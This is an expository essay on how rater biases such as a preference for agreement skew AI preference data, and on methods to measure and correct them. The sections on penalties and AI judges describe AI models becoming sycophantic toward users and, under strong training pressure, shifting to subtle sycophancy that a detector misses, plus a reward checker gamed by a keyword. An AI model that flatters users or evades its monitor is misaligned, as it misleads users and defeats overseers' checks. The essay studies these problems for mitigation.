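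Suppose the audit finds that, between two otherwise equal responses, raters choose the one that agrees 53% of the time. This could mean that people reasonably value agreement, or that agreement leads them into error. In the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding log-odds of 0.12 are the sum of the value raters place on agreement and their bias towards it. The value could be 0.12 with no bias, or zero with a bias of 0.12. Raters could also think agreement makes a response worse, with a value of −0.20, and have a bias of 0.32. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate the value from the bias.

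*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any set of actions is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce those actions.

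This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. So whatever an AI system does without knowing what the person wants, some possible reward function would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because several absurd explanations are very simple. Applied to a rater, they are:

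- She wants nothing and chooses out of fixed habit.
- She wants only to make exactly the choices she makes, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly those choices, and always fails.

A believable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, but the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

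An explanation of a rater's choices also fits just as well if we reverse both what the rater wants and whether they usually recognise it. A rater who wants helpful answers and usually recognises them makes the same choices as one who wants unhelpful answers and usually mistakes helpful ones for them. The two explanations are almost equally simple, but an AI system that acted on the second would try to be unhelpful.

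Critics reply that the argument would also rule out simplicity as a guide in physics. A physicist could explain every event in the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists all the events, yet simplicity still helps physicists find good theories. A defender can answer that physicists mainly want predictions, and two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for that. But two explanations of a rater may predict the same choices and still lead a developer to build different AI systems. This answer is incomplete, since physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions.

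Another reply is that a believable explanation can be complicated and still be the simplest one available. If a person's behaviour comes from real goals and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann have no proof that this is false, and they call their arguments on this point mostly qualitative. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the true one.

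Another objection is that people tell us about their biases. A rater might say that she chose the longer answer because she was in a hurry. This is useful evidence, but using it requires assuming that she is honest and understands her own reasons.

### What can separate a bias from a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", or judgments about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People make these assumptions when they judge one another, and their assumptions are often similar. For preference data, a developer might assume that raters want factual answers to be correct. Under that assumption, a rater who chooses a false answer has made a mistake, so checking raters' choices against known answers can reveal a bias.

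Economists use a similar approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal only differences in how much a person values the options, and that these values depend on both wants and beliefs. But if researchers assume that a player serving in a game wants to win, they can infer what the player believes from the choice of serve.

Researchers can also make assumptions about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) investigates whether a program can learn people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method, which first assumes that a person is nearly rational and then adjusts to fit systematic mistakes. That initial assumption rules out a rater who always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

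Knowing someone's bias can even make their choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so observers can't infer her preference from her route. They can infer an optimist's preference, because she takes the risk and heads for her favourite.

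These assumptions can be wrong, however, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that real human behaviour differs observably from data generated under the standard ones. Even a correct description of a bias may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who weigh the present and future inconsistently, for example by giving immediate rewards extra weight. Inverse reinforcement learning can't learn enough from such a person's behaviour to work out what would be best for them.

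Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, and his confidence may have convinced her that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, but the first would be more likely if an observer could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner. A developer could similarly record whether a rater opened the cited sources or chose the longer response after ten seconds.

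An observer may learn more by changing the situation than by watching. If Alice knew Bob's cards, her decision would show which outcome she wanted. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies this problem in people who use AI systems. It concludes that an observer can't tell, by watching alone, a biased user from an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled environment, and it turns to active intervention instead.

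A developer can test for a skew by giving some raters more time, or by telling them which claims are false before they choose. If raters under normal conditions choose agreeing responses 53% of the time and well-informed, unhurried raters choose them 50% of the time, haste or ignorance probably caused the difference. Calling the difference a bias still assumes that people's informed choices represent their preferences better than their hurried ones. Most people would accept this when an answer about history contains a false date. When a response is meant to comfort someone who is grieving, a quick reaction may be a better guide than careful analysis, and the developer has to decide which to count as the true value.

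## Reducing the skew while keeping what raters know

A developer who stops using human judgments because of a harmful skew also loses what people know. The alternatives are to change how people give their judgments, correct the judgments afterwards, or limit how far training can exploit the skew.

### Asking only for what the model doesn't know

A sales manager who writes a total forecast combines facts the computer has, such as last year's sales, with facts it lacks, such as a coming promotion. She makes random mistakes about both. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking her only how much the computer should change its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. The paper calls her answer the private information adjustment.

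Suppose the facts that only she knows move demand by a standard deviation of 8 cases. Her mistakes have a standard deviation of 6 cases on the public facts and 4 on the private ones. If the company asks for a total forecast and subtracts the computer's, the difference contains both kinds of mistake, with a variance of 36 + 16 = 52. If it asks only for the adjustment, the variance of the mistakes is 16. A program that makes the best use of each answer will shrink it to allow for the mistakes, which leaves this much of the original variance of 64 unexplained:

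- **Total forecast:** 64 × 52/(64 + 52) ≈ 29
- **Private information adjustment:** 64 × 16/(64 + 16) ≈ 13

The narrower question helps less if she is also unreliable about the private facts. If her mistakes about them had a standard deviation of 10, the two figures would be about 44 and 39. The paper proves both patterns in a simplified model, and experiments with students and online workers supported them. The two questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster.

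People who can see an algorithm's prediction don't naturally answer the narrower question. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants to predict demand for 20 products while viewing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

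Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 cases and the manager knows that a promotion will add 40. If she averages her own forecast of 140 with the algorithm's, she gets 120, which is 20 too low. For another product, the algorithm also predicts 100, and she guesses 120 but has no private information. Averaging gives 110, when she should have left the forecast at 100. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this kind of averaging raised prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used cut error by 25%. In a third, redesigning the task to steer people away from averaging and towards adjusting the forecast only for their private information cut error by 34%.

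The narrower question reduces noise, but people may still make their adjustments too large. The manufacturers' planners were already adjusting a baseline, and they raised it about twice as far as they should have. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie found a similar fault among professional economic forecasters. They split each forecast change into a response to public information and a remainder, and found that forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost every variable and horizon.

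An AI developer could try the same division of labour by having software check calculations and quotations, then asking raters only about clarity and tone. The experiments so far used numerical forecasts, so it is unclear whether this would reduce a skew in preference labels.

### Showing people their own errors

A company can also tell people about their bias and let them decide what to do about it. Balla and Setzer tested this in *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback* with 97 students, who estimated country populations, river lengths and mountain heights. After 15 questions, 51 students saw their average percentage error and the correct answers, while the other 46 saw a blank page. All of them then answered 15 new questions.

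| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average error moved in the right direction | 82.4% | 54.3% |
| Average absolute error fell | 64.7% | 52.2% |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but the difference in the second is not. About a fifth of the students who received feedback corrected in the right direction without becoming more accurate, and many of them overshot. In a second experiment with 61 people and different questions, 75.0% of those with feedback reduced their absolute error, compared with 44.8% of those without, a significant difference. These figures don't measure how much people improved.

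Balla and Setzer also simulated an automatic correction for the students who had received no feedback. If a student's first 15 answers were 50% too high on average, the program divided each later answer by 1.5. Only 26.1% of students did better in the second half than in the first, about half as many as with no correction. Correcting each category of question separately raised the figure to 50.0%.

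A few extreme errors can make this kind of correction harmful. If a student gives 14 exact answers and one that is ten times too high, the average error is +60%. The program would then divide every later answer by 1.6, making an exact answer 37.5% too low. The student could see from the feedback that only one answer was wrong. Balla and Setzer recommend using more past answers and suggest trying the median error instead of the mean.

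To give raters this kind of feedback, a developer needs questions with known answers. The developer could then tell a rater that she chose the agreeing response in 25% of the pairs where it was false. But the developer should also show her how often she rejected agreeing responses that were true, or she may learn to reject agreeing responses whether or not they are true.

### Having someone else rate the responses

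Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief. The rater may find agreement kinder, even knowing the belief is false, or may share the belief and think the response is correct. Raters should be most likely to share the belief when they wrote the prompt themselves, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone else rate the responses would produce less sycophantic AI systems.

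Suppose people choose the agreeing response 80% of the time if they share the false belief and 30% of the time if they don't. Whoever wrote the prompt shares the belief, so they would choose agreement 80% of the time when rating the responses themselves. If only a fifth of separate raters share it, they would choose agreement 40% of the time (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%), but if 70% share it, the rate would be 65%. Using separate raters therefore helps less when the mistake is more common, and it doesn't reduce the preference for kindness.

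Some evidence fits the conjecture. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added before its sycophancy rollback came from people judging answers to their own questions, as did the Chatbot Arena votes that favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. But neither case isolates the effect of who does the rating. A developer could test the conjecture directly by randomly assigning each pair of responses to the person who wrote the prompt or to someone else.

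The test should also measure what the developer loses by using separate raters. An author who asked for help with a spreadsheet knows whether the answer solved the problem, while a separate rater may have to guess. The developer could compromise by using authors' ratings for requests like this and separate raters for prompts that contain a disputed claim.

### Subtracting the predictable part of an adjustment

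When a company has past forecasts and outcomes, it can leave the forecasters alone and correct their numbers. Subtracting a constant works for a constant bias, but planners' errors usually grow with the size of their adjustments. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* therefore predicts the error from the adjustment:

1. For each product, divide past adjustments and past errors by the baseline forecast's average absolute error, so that large and small products are comparable.
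2. Fit a curve that predicts the error from the adjustment.
3. For a new forecast, convert the predicted error back into cases and subtract it.

One of the curves in the paper has this form for raised forecasts, with the error measured as forecast minus outcome:

predicted error = A × βA^γ/(1 + βA^γ)

Here A is the scaled adjustment, and the company estimates β and γ from its records, with separate values for lowered forecasts. The fraction is always below 1, so the correction can cancel an adjustment but never reverse it.

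Suppose β is 0.25, γ is 1, and the baseline for soup is typically off by 10 cases. The computer predicts 100 cases.

| Planner's forecast | Scaled adjustment A | Predicted error | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 2 cases | 108 |
| 120 | 2 | 6.7 cases | 113.3 |
| 140 | 4 | 20 cases | 120 |

The correction keeps most of a small adjustment and half of a large one. The paper tested the approach on 413 products from a consumer goods distributor, using about 80% of the data to fit the curves and the rest to test them.

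| | Baseline | Planners' forecast | Corrected with a power curve | Corrected with a flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute percentage error | 17.9% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Mean absolute error, relative to the baseline's average error for each product | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

By the second measure, the planners had barely improved on the computer, and the correction added several times as much accuracy as they had. The correction used only the baseline and the planners' adjustments, so the planners must have supplied useful information, but they had obscured much of it by overreacting.

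A straight line fitted to the same company's data would have come close to an old rule of thumb, which averages the computer's forecast and the manager's and so halves the manager's change. That rule would have made the spare-parts merchants' forecasts less accurate, because they overreacted only slightly. Their changes reduced the error variance by about 1,770, and halving every change would have cut that reduction by a sixth, to about 1,475. A company therefore has to estimate the correction from its own records.

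Even a well-estimated correction can make good forecasts worse, because it changes a carefully researched adjustment as much as a hunch of the same size. Balla and Setzer describe earlier research on corporate cash-flow forecasts in which automatic correction improved accuracy overall, but the largest corrections produced both the biggest improvements and the biggest failures. The earlier researchers therefore proposed showing experts the corrected figure and letting them override it.

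### Adding counterfactual pairs to preference data

Preference labels have no outcomes to compare with, so a developer can't fit an error curve to them. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used artificial examples to train reward models to give lower scores to responses with a particular trait. They started with pairs in which neither response had the trait, then had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to have more of it. They labeled the original winner as better than the rewrite. To keep the training data realistic, they mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and they trained the reward models further on this mix.

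Averaged over five traits, the gap between how often the reward models and people favoured the version with the trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

The averages hide large differences between traits. The table shows the change in disagreement with people.

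| Trait | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The method made the reward models worse on the last two traits because the models had no excess preference for either trait to remove. Before the extra training, they favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often than people did. Every artificial example had the trait in the rejected response, so training reduced the models' preference for both traits.

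A developer could avoid some of this by adding pairs that differ only in the trait and labelling them as ties. Wang and colleagues describe a proof by other researchers that, under simplifying assumptions, such ties make a reward model rely less on irrelevant traits without impairing what it learns about quality. But ties are appropriate only if people are indifferent to the trait. They would mislead the reward model about lists, which people in the study preferred.

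### Giving some labels more weight than others

Wang and colleagues changed how much each existing label counts in training rather than adding new ones. They used RM-Bench, a test with right and wrong answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The right answer is longer or has more formatting in its Easy comparisons, while the wrong answer does in its Hard ones. A reward model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

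The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original labels.
2. Estimate each label's susceptibility, which is how much the model's errors on each part of RM-Bench would change if that label counted slightly more.
3. Calculate the weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones.
4. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Retraining the model once for each of 74,508 labels would be impractical, so in step 2 the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model instead. If the versions that fit a label better also do better on Hard comparisons, giving that label more weight should improve the model on those comparisons.

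The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first set of weights used three groups of comparisons, and the second set divided each group into five subject areas.

| | Original labels | Weights from 3 groups | Weights from 15 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

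With the first set of weights, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. Much of its earlier success on Easy comparisons had come from style, so a successful correction should cause some loss there. But accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style can't help, also fell slightly, so the model had become less dependent on style without getting better at recognising quality.

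The first set of weights also unexpectedly lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safe requests that a model should not refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 labels in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these labels to 0.27, apparently in part because it treated them as examples of a preference for length, although raters had good reason to choose the full answer. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the improvement on Hard comparisons.

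When a calculated weight was negative, the researchers reversed the label. This trains the model on the opposite of what the rater chose, which goes further than reducing the rater's influence. The first set of weights reversed 5.3% of labels and the second reversed 18.1%. The second set avoided most of the damage to safe requests but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

The calculation took about 2,000 hours on advanced AI chips, but the weights can be reused. Weights from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 in a larger one, but only 2.8 in a Llama model. The researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. Like the counterfactual experiment, this one tested reward models rather than AI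 systems trained with them.

### Penalising agreement during training

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty whenever the AI system agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. For a given prompt, it is

penalty = max(0, λ × ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, a smaller λ means stronger optimisation pressure. The developer calculates m₁ by averaging exp(score/λ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ by doing the same over its correcting answers.

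If every agreeing answer scores 0.12 higher, as in the example where raters choose agreement 53% of the time, the penalty is 0.12. At λ = 0.1, this penalty brings the share of agreeing answers back from 77% to 50%. When scores vary, the penalty depends on λ. In the earlier example where a tenth of agreeing answers were terrible, no penalty is needed at λ = 20, but the formula gives 0.30 at λ = 1 and about 0.39 at λ = 0.1.

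The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections. The system can still learn from raters which corrections are clearest. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence.

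Preventing an increase in agreement may not be enough. In an earlier example, agreeing answers were slightly worse. Training on biased labels reduced agreement from 50% to 31%, whereas unbiased labels would have reduced it to 12%. The formula gives a penalty of zero in this case because agreement fell. Subtracting the measured skew of 0.12 would have brought agreement down to 12%, but doing so requires knowing how much of the raters' preference is bias.

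The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement as well as a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. On ordinary answers, AI detectors can be about as reliable as people. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared an AI judge with three people on sycophancy in models that process images and text. On whether the final answer was sycophantic, the judge's agreement with each person was 0.90 to 0.93 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement fell to between 0.28 and 0.48 on finer distinctions about how the model's reasoning had drifted, but people agreed with one another no better on these.

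People don't always agree on what counts as sycophancy, which limits how well anyone can validate a detector. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people classified 48 conversations using written guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 on the final verdict and only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue that invited agreement.

Training can make a detector less reliable by favouring the answers it misses. Suppose 45% of the starting model's answers openly agree with a user's false belief, 5% agree subtly by mentioning only evidence that supports the user, and 50% correct the user. Both kinds of agreement score 0.12 higher than corrections, but the detector catches only open agreement and penalises it by 0.12.

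| Type of answer | Before training | After training, λ = 0.1 | After training, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle agreement | 5% | 15% | about 95% |
| Open agreement | 45% | 40% | about 2% |
| Correction | 50% | 45% | about 2% |

Under strong pressure, nearly every answer is subtly sycophantic, but the detector flags almost none of them. Shapira and colleagues warn of this danger, but they didn't test their penalty in a full training run. They cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but those researchers selected the best of several answers rather than training the system against the penalty. A developer who uses a penalty should have people check a sample of answers that the detector passes, particularly late in training.

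### Replacing raters with AI judges or automatic checks

AI judges don't get tired or rush to earn more per hour, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from explicit rules or AI models instead of people. But an AI judge can have a larger skew than the raters it replaces. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, AI judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 80% of the time, far more often than people did. That rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, more than ten times the gap in the 53% example.

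The reward models in that experiment favoured sycophantic versions about as often as people did, so replacing them with these AI judges would have made the problem worse. The judges also differed from people most on length and vagueness. They were leading models from early 2025 or before, and the responses exaggerated each trait, so a developer should repeat the test with its own judge. If a developer uses one judge for every label, all the labels will share whatever bias it has.

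Automatic checks are safer where a task has a verifiable answer. A program that runs code against a set of tests gives the same result whatever the user believes about the code, so raters' preference for agreement can't affect it. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the fault lies in how the developer specified the check. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, a checker that rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy almost to zero. Automatic checks also can't assess whether an explanation is clear or suits a beginner, and raters' knowledge matters most for those judgments.

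A developer can use different sources for different labels. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied how to divide fact-checking between people and AI. The best policy it found used the AI's verdict alone when the AI was confident and gave uncertain cases to people, who could see the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

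This policy could fail for preference labels if the AI judge is confident in its biased choices. A judge that strongly favours agreement would be most confident about the pairs that people should review. The developer should compare the judge's confident choices with known answers before automating those labels.

### Deciding how much to correct

A developer should correct only a skew it has measured against an outside standard, such as known answers or the judgments of well-informed raters with enough time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people often prefer agreement where it is appropriate, so removing the whole preference would train a system to contradict users who are right.

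Suppose raters choose agreeing responses 53% of the time, but well-informed raters would choose them 52% of the time because agreement is sometimes useful. The raters' log-odds are 0.12 and the informed raters' are 0.08, so the bias is only 0.04. At λ = 0.1, starting from 50%, the outcomes are:

| Correction | Remaining score gap | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 77% |
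| Subtract the measured bias of 0.04 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Subtract the whole gap | 0 | 50% |

Leaving the labels alone produces 8 points too much agreement, while removing the whole preference produces 19 points too little. In general, subtracting a correction reduces the bias only if the correction is less than twice the true bias. If the estimate of the bias is very uncertain, the developer should subtract only part of it or collect more evidence first.

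After the correction, the developer should measure the skew and the accuracy again, on data that wasn't used to choose the correction. The reweighted reward model kept its overall accuracy on RM-Bench while losing 44 points on one kind of request, so the developer should also look separately at cases where the trait is helpful, such as valid claims that deserve agreement and instructions that are easier to follow as a list. If accuracy falls on those cases, the correction has removed something the raters were right about.
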